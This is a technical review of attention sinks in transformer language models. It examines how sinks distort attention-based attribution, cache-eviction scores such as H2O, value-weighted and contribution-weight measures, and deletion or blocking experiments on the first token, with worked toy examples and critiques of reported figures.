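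### A translation model with 83 to 91% of its attention on sinks

Cross-attention in a translation model has no causal mask, so it shows how a sink alone affects attention scores. At each step, the decoder can attend to every token of the source sentence. Researchers often use the cross-attention weights to see which source word corresponds to which translated word. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* measured these weights in the 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200 as it translated 1,000 English sentences into Swahili, Kikuyu, Somali and Luo.

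Between 83% and 91% of the attention went to tokens that aren't words, depending on the target language. Special tokens, chiefly the end-of-sequence token, received 78% to 87% of the attention. The paper's introduction emphasises language tags and punctuation, but punctuation received only about 3% and language tags 2% or less. In a smaller test with German, Turkish, Chinese and Hindi, words received 17% to 20%.

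The share of attention left for words differs enough between languages to cause the comparison error described above. Words received 16.5% of the attention in translation into Swahili and 9.4% in translation into Kikuyu. A source word with 3% of the total attention therefore has 18% of the attention to words for Swahili and 32% for Kikuyu.

The paper's remedy is to filter out the other tokens. For an attention vector $\mathbf a$ and a mask $\mathbf m$ that is 1 for words and 0 for everything else, the filtered vector is

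$$\mathbf a^{*} = \frac{\mathbf a \odot \mathbf m}{\sum_i a_i m_i},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. The researchers apply this at each decoding step, layer and head, and only then average. When they fed the decoder the correct translation so far, a measure they call similarity rose from 36.7% before filtering to 70.7% after. They conclude that unfiltered attention underestimates similarity by nearly a factor of two.

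The name suggests a comparison between languages or between sentences, but the paper defines similarity as the cosine between a sentence's average attention vector $\bar{\mathbf a}$ and a uniform distribution over its $n$ tokens. Because the weights sum to 1, this equals

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}\,\lVert \bar{\mathbf a}\rVert},$$

which is high when attention is spread out and low when it is concentrated. Removing the largest peak will normally raise it, whatever the remaining attention looks like. Take a sentence of 22 tokens in which the end-of-sequence token gets 0.83 and the other 21 share the rest evenly. The similarity is 0.26 before filtering and 1 after, yet the head has no preference for any word. The rise from 36.7% to 70.7% therefore confirms that the filter removed a large peak. It isn't evidence that the filtered weights match the words better, which would require a comparison with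 known word alignments. The researchers inspected the most-attended words by hand and found them plausible.

The same caution applies to a second finding. Similarity was lower when the model had to continue from its own output instead of the correct translation, and filtering widened this gap from 8.0 to 16.9 percentage points. But filtering also nearly doubled both similarity scores, so the gap grew only from 22% to 24% of the higher score, although the text gives the unfiltered percentage as about 13%.

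Other figures in the paper conflict. Words receive 30% to 35% of the original attention in one passage, but 9% to 17% in the breakdown it cites. Language tags receive 40% to 45% in another passage, but at most 2% in the breakdown. The reported entropies after filtering, between 6.50 and 6.89 bits, are possible only with at least 90 source tokens, but the average sentence has 22. The paper bases a claim about Somali word order partly on these entropies, so that claim needs checking. The large share of attention on the end-of-sequence token is more credible, because the breakdown is consistent across languages and agrees with the paper's main claim.

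### Accumulated attention in cache eviction

Importance scores based on attention are also used to save memory. While a language model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a cache to avoid recomputing them. The cache grows with the text. *H2O* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model with 30 billion parameters, whose cache takes up 180 GB for 128 texts of 1,024 tokens each. An eviction method keeps the cache small by deleting the keys and values of the tokens rated least important.

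H2O keeps a running total of the attention each token has received. It reserves half of the cache for the most recent tokens and, when the cache is full, deletes the token with the lowest total from the rest. Zhang and colleagues call the tokens with the highest totals "heavy hitters". They tested OPT-30B with the cache limited to 20% of its full size. On COPA, a two-choice test of causal reasoning, accuracy fell from 85% to 48%, no better than guessing, when the cache kept only recent tokens. When it also kept heavy hitters, accuracy was 84%. Results on three other tasks followed the same pattern.

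These results don't show that accumulated attention finds informative words. The cache with only recent tokens also lacked the first token, and Xiao and colleagues showed that losing the initial tokens is enough to break a model. The first token normally accumulates the most attention, so much of the recovery could come from keeping that sink. The same confound affects another experiment, in which masking the heavy hitters, the tokens with the most accumulated attention, sharply reduced accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also found that a word's accumulated attention correlates strongly with how often it co-occurs with other words in the data, which suggests that the score partly measures how common a word is.

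At several cache sizes, H2O predicted text better than the method of Xiao and colleagues, which keeps the first few tokens and the recent ones. The other heavy hitters therefore probably contribute something, although the comparison used a single text.

Giving the sink the highest score is correct for eviction, because the model needs the sink in the cache even if it carries no information. But the bias from the mask is harmful. *ZipCache* (2024) points out that when a prompt ends with a question, the words of the question have had the least time to accumulate attention, so the method rates them as unimportant. H2O's reserve of recent tokens protects them only until enough new text has followed.

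Garcia (2026), in *Protection Is (Nearly) All You Need*, tested whether the choice of score matters much. Models answered questions with a cache of 256 tokens, about 13% of a typical prompt, using seven eviction methods that included a version of H2O and random deletion. All seven methods failed when they didn't protect the start and end of the prompt. In Qwen2.5-3B, the best F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) was 0.038, compared with 0.315 for the full cache. Reserving 10% of the cache for each end recovered between 69% and 90% of full-cache quality across seven models, and the differences between scoring methods became small. The near-zero results probably don't apply to the original H2O, which always keeps recent tokens.

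According to Garcia, attention-based methods kept the sink and dropped the rest because, in a sample of 30 prompts, the first token took about 75% of the attention while other tokens near the ends got about 0.41 times an even share. This may be the comparison error. If the 75% refers to the whole prompt, the average non-sink token gets only 0.25 times an even share, and the tokens near the ends receive more attention than most.

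### Eviction scores after H2O

According to *Learning how to Forget* (Seeger, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), H2O itself is not widely used, mainly because existing versions are slow. Fast implementations of attention don't return the summed weights that H2O needs, so these versions have to use slow ones. Seeger and colleagues wrote a faster implementation, and variants of H2O were the best eviction methods in their experiments.

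They also tested the bias toward older tokens by dividing each token's total by the time it had spent in the cache. Almost no other correction for this bias is needed in a cache of fixed size, because every position attends over the same number of tokens once the cache is full. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B separately with each score, using a cache of 32,768 tokens.

| Score | Natural Questions, 64k | Natural Questions, 128k | TriviaQA, 64k | TriviaQA, 128k |
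|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed attention | 41.0 | 16.3 | 68.2 | 39.5 |
| Divided by time in cache | 45.2 | 38.5 | 72.8 | 67.2 |
| Summed attention, pooled over a batch of texts | 40.8 | 37.0 | 70.7 | 70.2 |

*Question-answering scores from Seeger and colleagues for texts of about 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, processed in chunks of 2,048.*

The correction makes a modest difference at 64,000 tokens and a large one at 128,000, which is expected if old tokens keep adding to their totals. But the method in the third row, which the original H2O code uses, does about as well without any correction for time. Pooling makes all texts in a batch keep the same cache slots, and Seeger and colleagues don't know why it was designed that way. On a task that hides one fact in 256,000 tokens, the corrected score did much better than the pooled one (96% against 43%).

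Other methods change which attention they count. SnapKV uses only the attention from the last few positions of the prompt. *Compactor* (2025) notes that this works especially well if those positions contain the question. It proposes computing the score without the causal mask, so that every token can receive attention from every position. Past attention is only a proxy for whether later positions will need a token, which is what matters for eviction. *Expected Attention* (2025) therefore estimates the attention from future queries. *KVpop* (2026) trains a model to predict this attention and can optionally divide it by the number of future positions that can attend to the token, since early tokens would otherwise have larger totals here too.

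Kim and Park (2026), in *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, use an idea close to rollout. They treat attention weights as links between tokens and apply PageRank, the algorithm for ranking web pages, so that a token scores highly if other high-scoring tokens attend to it. They then multiply each token's score by the length of its value vector. With 75% of the cache removed, their method scored 44.4 on a set of long-text tasks in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 40.8 for SnapKV and 45.4 for the full cache. In Gemma-3-12B, SnapKV did slightly better, scoring 44.4 against 43.3. H2O was not among the five methods they compared.

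Their method assigns the sinks an infinite score instead of computing one before it chooses which tokens to keep. This is probably because multiplying by a short value vector could otherwise lower their scores enough for the method to delete them.

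## Does the first token contribute as much as its attention weight suggests?

A large attention weight on a short value vector adds little to a head's output. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured this effect in BERT by scoring each token by the length of its weighted value vector, $a_{ij}\lVert \tilde v_j \rVert$, a method they called norm-based analysis. They used 992 Wikipedia segments provided by Clark and colleagues, so the two sets of results are comparable. [CLS], [SEP], full stops and commas again received large attention weights, but their contributions were generally small when measured by the length of the weighted vectors.

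These tokens tend to have shorter vectors when their attention weights are higher. The rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69 for [SEP], −0.34 for [CLS] and −0.25 for full stops and commas, but only −0.06 for all other tokens. This supports the idea that attention to [SEP] is a no-op. It probably also explains the small gradients that Clark and colleagues found, because a slight change in an attention weight alters the output in proportion to the length of the value vector.

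BERT also has shorter vectors for common words. A word's frequency rank (1 for the most common word) had a correlation of 0.75 with its vector length but only 0.06 with its attention weight. A heat map of attention weights therefore doesn't show most of the reduction in how much frequent words contribute.

Kobayashi and colleagues also compared the two scores with known word alignments, in a German-to-English translation model. For each English word, they picked the German token with the highest score. In the best layer, the alignment error rate was 29.8% with attention weights and 25.0% with value-weighted attention. The average over all layers fell from 68.5% to 60.4%. Some of this improvement may come from the end-of-sentence token, which attracts a lot of attention but has a short vector. When this token scored highest, the English word counted as unaligned. Filtering out the token might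 have helped the attention weights just as much, but the experiment didn't include that comparison.

### How short is the sink's vector?

The toy head from the previous section gave the BOS token 0.70 of its attention, "The" 0.05, "capital" 0.10 and "France" 0.15. Suppose the BOS token's projected value vector has length 0.1 and the others have length 1. Multiplying each attention weight by the length of its vector gives 0.07, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. The BOS token's share falls from 70% to about 19%, and "France" now has the largest share, about 41%.

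The new ranking depends on the length of the BOS vector, and the BOS token would still rank first if that length were above 0.21. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) compared the length of the first token's value vector with the median length in the same head. Across five Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral models, the median ratio was between 0.05 and 0.30. (The paper describes this as 3 to 10 times shorter, but a ratio of 0.05 means 20 times shorter.) In the toy head, the BOS token would drop to last place at 0.05, but at 0.30 it would score 0.21 and stay first.

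Value-weighting doesn't always remove the sink from the top of a ranking. Mudarisov and colleagues grouped heads by the position that most often makes the largest contribution, and in some models the largest group was the heads where that position was the sink.

### Contribution weights

Vectors can also reinforce or cancel each other, which their lengths don't show. Cunningham and Muça Cirone account for this by measuring how far each weighted vector points in the direction of the output. Taking the inner product of both sides of $o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\tilde v_j$ with $o_i$ and dividing by $\lVert o_i\rVert^2$ gives

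$$1 = \sum_{j\le i} \frac{\langle o_i,\, a_{ij}\tilde v_j\rangle}{\lVert o_i\rVert^2}.$$

Each term of this sum is the contribution weight of one token. With the inner product written as lengths and a cosine, it becomes

$$c_{ij} = a_{ij}\cdot\frac{\lVert\tilde v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\cdot\cos(o_i,\tilde v_j).$$

A token's contribution weight is the product of its attention weight, the length of its value vector relative to the output, and the vector's alignment with the output. The contribution weight is negative if the vector points against the output, but the contribution weights of all tokens still sum to 1.

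Suppose the three words in the toy head have identical value vectors. The last two columns show the contribution weights for two possible directions of the BOS vector.

| Token | Attention weight | Share of value-weighted attention | Contribution, BOS at a cosine of −0.2 to the words | Contribution, BOS directly opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 70% | 19% | 1% | −30% |
| The | 5% | 14% | 17% | 22% |
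| capital | 10% | 27% | 33% | 43% |
| France | 15% | 41% | 50% | 65% |

*Percentages are rounded, so some columns don't add up to exactly 100%.*

At a cosine of −0.2, close to what researchers have measured, the BOS token's contribution is almost zero. The BOS vector slightly reduces the output in the words' direction and adds a little in a perpendicular direction, and the two effects nearly cancel in the formula.

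Contribution weights can become extreme when the output is short. If one token adds 1 in some direction and another adds −0.9, the output is 0.1 and their contribution weights are 10 and −9. Heads that perform a no-op have short outputs, so weights computed within a single head are least stable where sinks are strongest. Cunningham and Muça Cirone reduce this problem in most of their results by using the combined output of all heads in the layer as $o_i$. The weights then sum to 1 over all tokens and heads together, and a head that adds little to the layer gets small weights.

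### The first token in Llama models

Cunningham and Muça Cirone averaged the first token's attention weight over layers, heads and positions in three Llama models, using texts from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

| Average for the first token | 1B model | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.632 | 0.708 | 0.708 |
| Value-weighted attention | 0.147 | 0.159 | 0.159 |
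| Contribution weight | 0.243 | 0.142 | 0.142 |

They highlight the largest model, where the first token receives 70.8% of the attention but supplies only 14.2% of the output, a fivefold reduction. However, the figures for the 3B and 8B models are identical. Two models with different numbers of layers and heads are very unlikely to match to three decimals on all three measures, so one set is probably a copying error. The paper's text quotes the 8B figures, so the 3B figures are more likely to be wrong.

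The paper also says that contribution weights reduce the first token's share further than value-weighted attention does. But in the 1B model, the share is higher with contribution weights (0.243) than with value-weighted attention (0.147). The two measures may not be on the same scale, because contribution weights sum to 1, while value-weighted attention depends on the length of a model's vectors and the formula for these averages doesn't rescale it.

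Part of the fivefold reduction also comes from how the measures weight heads. The attention average counts every head equally, while the contribution weights give little influence to heads with short outputs. Those heads often have the strongest sinks, so the reduction doesn't describe a typical head.

The attention weight greatly exaggerates the first token's contribution, but in these models that contribution, 14.2%, is still large for one token. If attention were spread evenly over a text of 1,000 tokens, the first token would get an average weight of 0.0075, and 0.142 is about 19 times that.

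Sinks also make attention look more selective than it is. Cunningham and Muça Cirone measured this with entropy, which is low when a few tokens hold most of the weight. In LLaMA-8B, the average entropy of the attention weights was 1.21 with the first token and 2.61 without it. With natural logarithms, these values correspond to spreading the weight evenly over about 3 and 14 tokens. A head that gives most of its attention to the sink and spreads the rest widely may therefore appear to focus on a few tokens in the full attention map.

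Among the remaining tokens, multiplying attention weights by vector length lowered the entropy only from 2.61 to 2.58. Contribution weights lowered it to 2.27, equivalent to an even spread over about 10 tokens. So outside the sink, differences in direction do more than differences in length to separate tokens that contribute from those that don't.

### Which factor matters most?

Cunningham and Muça Cirone also tested how well one or two of the three factors predict the contribution weight in Llama-3.1-8B. They used 32 texts of up to 512 tokens and sampled 5 million data points for each regression. The table shows the share of the variance (R²) that each combination explains.

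| Factors multiplied together | First token | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.079 | 0.449 |
| Relative length | 0.027 | 0.000 |
| Cosine with the output | 0.518 | 0.028 |
| Attention weight × length | 0.157 | 0.579 |
| Attention weight × cosine | 0.611 | 0.834 |
| Length × cosine | 0.725 | 0.021 |

The contribution weight is the product of attention weight, length and direction, so all three together would explain all of its variance. For ordinary tokens, attention weight alone explains less than half of the variance, and adding direction helps much more than adding length. Scores that correct only for length, such as value-weighted attention, therefore omit the more useful correction for the tokens that users usually want to rank. Results were very similar on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

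For the first token, the attention weight explains only 8% of the variance in the token's contribution. Cunningham and Muça Cirone conclude that the contribution is independent of the attention weight. This is too strong, because a low R² may just mean that the attention weight varies less than the other factors. For example, if every head gave the first token a weight of exactly 0.9, the weight would explain none of the differences between contributions, but changing it would still change every contribution.

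The factors also overlap, because when a head gives the first token more attention, its output turns toward that token's value vector, which raises the cosine. Some of the variance that the regression assigns to direction may therefore come from attention.

### Do sinks suppress other tokens?

Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that the first token also plays an active role. In Llama-3.1-8B, its projected value vector has an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 with other tokens' vectors, which average about 0.2 with each other. Mudarisov and colleagues found a negative median similarity, between about −0.1 and −0.2, in all five of their models.

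According to Cunningham and Muça Cirone, this opposition suppresses unwanted information. A head gives many ordinary tokens a small weight that it cannot reduce to zero. Because these tokens' vectors share a direction, their small contributions add up in that direction, and the sink's vector counteracts them.

Suppose the average of the other tokens' vectors has length 1, and the sink's vector has length 0.1 and a cosine of −0.2 with that average. If the sink gets a share $\alpha$ of the attention, the other tokens contribute $1-\alpha$ in the direction of the average, and the sink contributes $-0.02\alpha$.

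| Attention to the sink | Push from other tokens | Push back from the sink | Share cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.014 | 5% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.019 | 38% |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.020 | 98% |

The sink's opposition is therefore negligible in the toy head and matters only in heads that give the sink almost all their attention, which fits its proposed role of cancelling weak, scattered attention. Even in those heads, most of the suppression comes from the small weights on the ordinary tokens. When the sink's attention weight is 0.95, those small weights alone reduce the ordinary tokens' push from 1 to 0.05.

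Cunningham and Muça Cirone also studied how the length of a head's output depends on $\alpha$. If $s$ is the length of the sink's vector, $w$ the length of the other tokens' average vector and $\theta$ the angle between them, then

$$\lVert o_i\rVert = \sqrt{\alpha^2 s^2 + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,s\,w\cos\theta + (1-\alpha)^2 w^2}.$$

They treat $w$ and $\theta$ as roughly constant within a head, which fits Llama-3.1-8B quite well. The output is then shortest at

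$$\alpha^{*} = \frac{w^2 - s\,w\cos\theta}{w^2 - 2\,s\,w\cos\theta + s^2},$$

which is below 1. A head would therefore be at its quietest when the sink receives a little less than all the attention. They attribute this to the opposition between the vectors.

The formula doesn't support that explanation. With the numbers above, the output is shortest when the sink's weight is 0.97, where its length is 0.096, compared with 0.100 when the sink gets all the attention. If the sink's vector were perpendicular to the others, the minimum would still be below 1, at 0.99, so the opposition moves the minimum slightly but isn't needed to produce it. The paper also emphasises that the curve is convex, but that is true for any pair of vectors.

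### Setting the sink's value vector to zero

The first token's value vector is short, but it does affect the model's predictions. Cunningham and Muça Cirone multiplied it by a factor between 0 and 1 in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, using 128 texts of 1,024 tokens. Perplexity rose steadily as the factor fell toward zero, although erasing the vector should do little harm if a sink is only a place to put unused attention. Scaling the vector is a cleaner test than deleting the token because the key stays in place and continues to draw attention away from other tokens.

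Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, report that setting the first token's value vector to zero barely reduces performance. They treat a head's output as the average of the other tokens' value vectors multiplied by $1-\alpha$. In this account, the sink's attention weight, $\alpha$, acts as a gate, like the explicit gates of Qiu and colleagues, and its own value vector is negligible. The two results are compatible if the rise in perplexity was small. Otherwise, differences in models, layers or tests must explain the conflict.

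Even a large rise in perplexity wouldn't show that the opposition is responsible. At a cosine of −0.2, 96% of the squared length of the sink's vector is perpendicular to the direction of the other tokens. If the text always starts with the same BOS token, this vector is always the same, so later layers may depend on it as a constant. Sun, Chen and colleagues found a similar dependence on massive activations, where setting the values to zero did great damage but replacing them with averages did none. A more specific test would remove only the opposing part of the sink's vector.

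Cunningham and Muça Cirone also plotted the outputs of individual heads before and after they erased the sink's vector. The shortest outputs lay outside a cone that contains 90% of the ordinary value vectors before the erasure, and inside it afterward. One would expect this whether or not suppression is useful, because without the sink's vector the output is a weighted sum of ordinary value vectors.

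Evidence from other models suggests that the direction of a sink's value vector can matter. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) studies models that combine text with other inputs, such as sound and video. Strengthening the part of each head's output that lies along the sink's value vector, then rescaling the output to its original length, consistently improved performance.

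A sink can also be useful when its value vector is zero. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) adds a sink token to diffusion language models. A model with 0.5 billion parameters still benefited from this token when the researchers forced its value vector to zero in every layer. Gu and colleagues also found that their small models readily used an extra key with a value of zero. Suppression by an opposing vector may therefore occur in some trained models, but it can't be the general reason sinks exist.

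Some sinks have long value vectors. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such a sink can dominate the output at many positions. A high weight on a sink therefore doesn't show that its contribution is small.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

To find out which score best identifies important tokens, Cunningham and Muça Cirone used two removal tests from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) describes comprehensiveness in the original tests as the change in a classifier's confidence from removing the words that an explanation rates as important, and sufficiency as the change from keeping only those words. A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

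Cunningham and Muça Cirone adapted the tests to language models. They rank tokens separately in each layer and measure the perplexity (PPL) of the model's predictions. For a removal rate $p$, the two measures amount to

$$\text{Comp}_p = \text{PPL}(\text{without the top } p) - \text{PPL}(\text{original}),$$

$$\text{Suff}_p = \text{PPL}(\text{without the bottom } p) - \text{PPL}(\text{original}).$$

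They "remove" a token by setting its projected value vectors to zero, so it keeps its attention weight but adds nothing to the output. The changes in one layer carry over to all later layers.

The researchers compared four scores, each averaged over all positions that can attend to the token: attention weight, value-weighted attention, value-weighted attention divided by the length of the layer's output, and the absolute value of the contribution weight. They tested Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. On GSM8K, contribution weights did best at every removal rate in all four models, and attention weights generally did worst. The results on FineWeb-Edu were similar, except when the researchers removed highly ranked tokens in DeepSeek-7B. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, ranking tokens by contribution weight also led to the smallest loss of accuracy on several question-answering and language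 tasks when low-ranked tokens were removed.

These are good results for ranking ordinary tokens, but the test somewhat favours contribution weights. Subtracting a token's weighted vector from the output reduces the output's length in its original direction by a fraction exactly equal to the token's contribution weight. The score therefore predicts the immediate effect of the intervention used to evaluate it. Replacing a word in the prompt would be a more independent test.

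### The role of protected sinks

In their main tests, Cunningham and Muça Cirone prevented every ranking from removing sinks by protecting any token whose vector had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the BOS token's vector. They explain that removing sinks would do disproportionate damage under the attention-based scores and confound a test of semantic importance.

This choice makes sense if the aim is to rank words by their content, but it excludes the tokens on which attention and contribution disagree most. The main results therefore show that contribution weights rank the remaining tokens better, but not that they handle sinks better.

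In an appendix, the researchers repeated the tests without this protection. When they removed the tokens with the highest attention-based scores, performance collapsed immediately. When they removed those with the highest contribution weights instead, it declined much more gradually. Cunningham and Muça Cirone see this as evidence that attention-based scores wrongly rank sinks as the most critical tokens.

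However, attention did best on this test under the researchers' own definition of comprehensiveness, which treats a score as more faithful when removing its top-ranked tokens raises perplexity more. They count a large rise as a success when sinks are protected but as a failure when they aren't.

Comprehensiveness measures how much damage a removal causes, but not why. A model may fail because it has lost the word "France" or because it has lost a vector that every layer depends on. Someone could exploit this by ranking the sink first and all other tokens in random order. In a text of 500 tokens, removing the top 1% would remove the sink and four random tokens, and comprehensiveness would be high if losing the sink made the model fail.

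A ranking that puts sinks first also scores well on sufficiency, because the test removes the lowest-ranked tokens first and so keeps the sinks. In the appendix, most of the scores rated some of Qwen3-8B's several sinks as unimportant, so removing the lowest-ranked tokens removed these sinks early, and performance fell. A score can therefore do badly on sufficiency because it correctly rates a sink as having little content. Models with a single sink remained stable, presumably because even the contribution weights rank the first token well above average.

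The collapse is also hard to reconcile with Fu and colleagues' finding that zeroing the first token's value vector does almost no harm. The choice of layers may explain the difference. The collapse occurred when the researchers removed tokens in every layer, while their test of suppression left the earliest layers alone. In those layers, the first token's attention output helps trigger the massive activations that produce the sink. Zeroing its value vector there could prevent the sink from forming, which would change the attention weights of later layers and do much more damage than losing one short vector.

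Researchers had already found other weaknesses in these measures. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a way to inflate both scores. On one dataset, the method raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65, while the classifier's F1 score stayed at 58.2. Sinks cause a similar problem even when no one is trying to inflate the scores. A comprehensiveness score for a language model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the sinks could be among the tokens removed.

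### Value-aware cache reduction

Value vectors can also improve the scores used to decide which tokens to keep in a model's cache. In *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator*, Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024) multiply a token's accumulated attention by the length of its value vector. They measure length as the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries, which worked slightly better than the usual Euclidean length.

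With half of the cache kept, the new score beat H2O's accumulated attention on 12 of 16 long-text tasks in both LLaMA2-7B-chat and Vicuna-7B. In LLaMA2, it averaged 32.2 across all tasks, compared with 31.8 for H2O and 32.7 for the full cache. In Vicuna, it averaged 31.5, compared with 30.5 for H2O and 31.8 for the full cache. It also beat Scissorhands, a method that counts only recent attention, on 13 tasks in LLaMA2 and 14 in Vicuna.

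Guo and colleagues note, however, that sinks' short value vectors greatly lower their scores, so the method could delete them by accident. They therefore always keep the first 20 tokens in LLaMA2 and the first 40 in Vicuna, whatever their scores. They added this rule only to their own versions of H2O and Scissorhands, so some of the improvement may come from keeping the start of the prompt, which Garcia found to be very important, rather than from the value vectors.

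A short vector is a poor guide to the effect of deleting a token from the cache because deletion also changes the other attention weights. If token $j$ disappears, the softmax divides each remaining weight by $1-a_{ij}$. The output therefore changes by

$$\Delta o_i = \frac{a_{ij}}{1-a_{ij}}\,(o_i - v_j),$$

where $o_i$ is the head's output before the projection $W_O$ and $v_j$ is the value vector. *PeekKV* (2026) derives the exact change for a single deleted token, and *CAOTE* (2025) also scores tokens by the change in attention output.

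The same formula holds for projected vectors, so it applies to the toy head. At a cosine of −0.2, deleting "France" changes the output by a vector of length 0.13. Deleting the BOS token changes it by a vector of length 0.72, because the three words then share all the attention and the output's length grows from 0.29 to 1. Deleting the BOS token therefore has by far the largest effect, even though the token contributes only 1% of the output.

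Most cache methods avoid the problem with a fixed rule. According to *BellowsKV* (2026), nearly every method since that of Xiao and colleagues always keeps a group of sink tokens and the most recent tokens. Once the sinks are protected, adding the lengths of value vectors to the score doesn't always improve the ranking. *KVCompose* (2025) reports that these lengths vary by a factor of up to about 100, but that attention alone was a reliable score in its experiments. *SelKV* (2026) instead builds on the score of Guo and colleagues, because a token can receive high attention and still have a value vector close to zero.

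Value vectors may become more useful for measuring token importance in newer models with weaker sinks. *ValueDiff* (2026) argues that in these models, keys distinguish tokens less clearly and value vectors are more diverse. It therefore deletes tokens with nearly redundant value vectors first.

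## How do sinks distort scores obtained by deleting or perturbing tokens?

Perturbation scores, unlike attention weights, measure an actual change in the output. But when a token is a sink, the size of that change depends heavily on how the experimenter removes it. In the toy head of the previous section, deleting the BOS token changed the output over five times as much as deleting "France" did, although the BOS token's weighted value vector was about half as long (0.07 against 0.15).

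### Four interventions on the first token

Masking a sink and replacing it are very different experiments, though for most words the choice may not matter much. Descriptions of perturbation methods often treat different kinds of removal as interchangeable. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), for example, describes occlusion as masking or replacing each token and measuring the change in a target score, such as the log-probability of a generated token.

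| Intervention | What it changes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the token from the input | Every later token moves up one place, and the second token becomes the first | The model's ability to build a new sink |
| Block attention to the token | Its weight becomes zero, and all other weights grow | The positions of the other tokens |
| Set its value vector to zero | Its contribution disappears | All attention weights in that layer |
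| Replace it with another token | The content at position 1 | The position and, in many models, the sink |

After the first token is deleted, the next token can attend only to itself, so in many models it becomes a sink too. The deletion score then measures the effect of switching from one sink to another, which may be small. The deletion also shifts the position of every remaining token. The distances between these tokens stay the same, which is what matters for attention in models that encode position with rotations, but GPT-2 gives each token a different position vector.

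Blocking can have a similar result if it applies from the start of the text and in every layer. Position 2 can then attend only to itself, and *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* produced a sink at position 16 in this way. If blocking begins after the model has processed part of the text, the model has already computed the earlier tokens' keys and values with the old sink present, so none of those tokens is likely to replace it.

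Of the four interventions, replacement comes closest to testing the token's content, although the result depends on the substitute.

### Blocking a sink amplifies everything else

Blocking token 1 divides every other attention weight by $1-a_{i1}$, as deleting it from the cache does. Blocking a token with a weight of 0.05 multiplies the other weights by 1.05, while blocking a sink multiplies them by 3.33 if its weight is 0.70 and by 20 if its weight is 0.95. The factor is largest in the heads that gave the sink the most attention. If those heads were performing a no-op, blocking the sink makes them active.

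The change in a head's output, from $o_i$ to $o'_i$, therefore has two parts:

$$o'_i - o_i = -a_{i1}\tilde v_1 + \frac{a_{i1}}{1-a_{i1}}\,(o_i - a_{i1}\tilde v_1).$$

The first part is the loss of the token's own contribution, which is the only change if we set its value vector to zero. The second part is the amplification of the other tokens' contributions. The table gives the length of each part for the toy head, where the BOS token's value vector has length 0.1 and the words all have the same value vector, of length 1.

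| Blocked token | Attention weight | Other weights multiplied by | Lost contribution | Amplification of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 0.70 | 3.33 | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| The | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| capital | 0.10 | 1.11 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| France | 0.15 | 1.18 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

When one of the three words is deleted, most of the change comes from losing that word's contribution. When the BOS token is deleted, the amplification is ten times as large as the lost contribution. A single deletion score per token therefore mostly measures lost contribution for the words and amplification for the BOS token.

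### Evicting the first tokens from the cache

The best-known evidence on blocking comes from Xiao and colleagues, who wanted models to process endless text with a fixed-size cache. The obvious method keeps the keys and values of only the most recent tokens, so once the text outgrows the cache, new tokens can no longer attend to the first one. Using 400,000 tokens from a collection of books, Xiao and colleagues compared this method with caches of the same total size that always kept the first one, two or four tokens.

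| Model | Recent tokens only | One initial token kept | Two kept | Four kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 |
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

*Perplexity. The cache held 4,096 tokens for Llama-2 and 2,048 for the other models.*

Removing the initial tokens multiplies Llama-2-7B's perplexity by about 350 but raises Falcon-7B's by less than 50%. Only Llama-2 needs more than one initial token restored to recover fully, though restoring the first token alone reverses 96% of the rise in its log-perplexity.

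A second experiment tested whether the content of the initial tokens matters. It ran Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens with a cache of 1,024 tokens. Perplexity was 5,158.07 when the cache kept only recent tokens, 5.40 when it also kept the first four, and 5.60 when line breaks replaced those four. Evicting the four tokens raises the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) by 6.86, while replacing them with line breaks raises it by 0.04. About 99.5% of the increase from eviction therefore comes from having no initial tokens in the cache, rather than from losing their particular content.

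Line breaks aren't a completely neutral substitute, because they often become sinks themselves. But nearly any token can develop massive activations at the first position of a Llama 2 model, so other words would probably have worked too. A more serious limitation is that the first four words of a book have almost no bearing on a sentence 20,000 tokens later. The experiment shows that a token can have an enormous effect without relevant content, but the content of a first token could obviously still matter in other cases, such as a ten-word prompt that begins with "France".

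Removing the initial tokens also ruins answers to questions unrelated to those tokens. Xiao and colleagues joined multiple-choice questions from the ARC-Easy set into one long stream and scored the answers by exact match. Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 71.25% when it saw each question separately, 3.58% in the stream when the cache kept only recent tokens, and 71.34% when the cache also kept four initial tokens. For nearly every question in the stream, those four tokens belonged to a different question.

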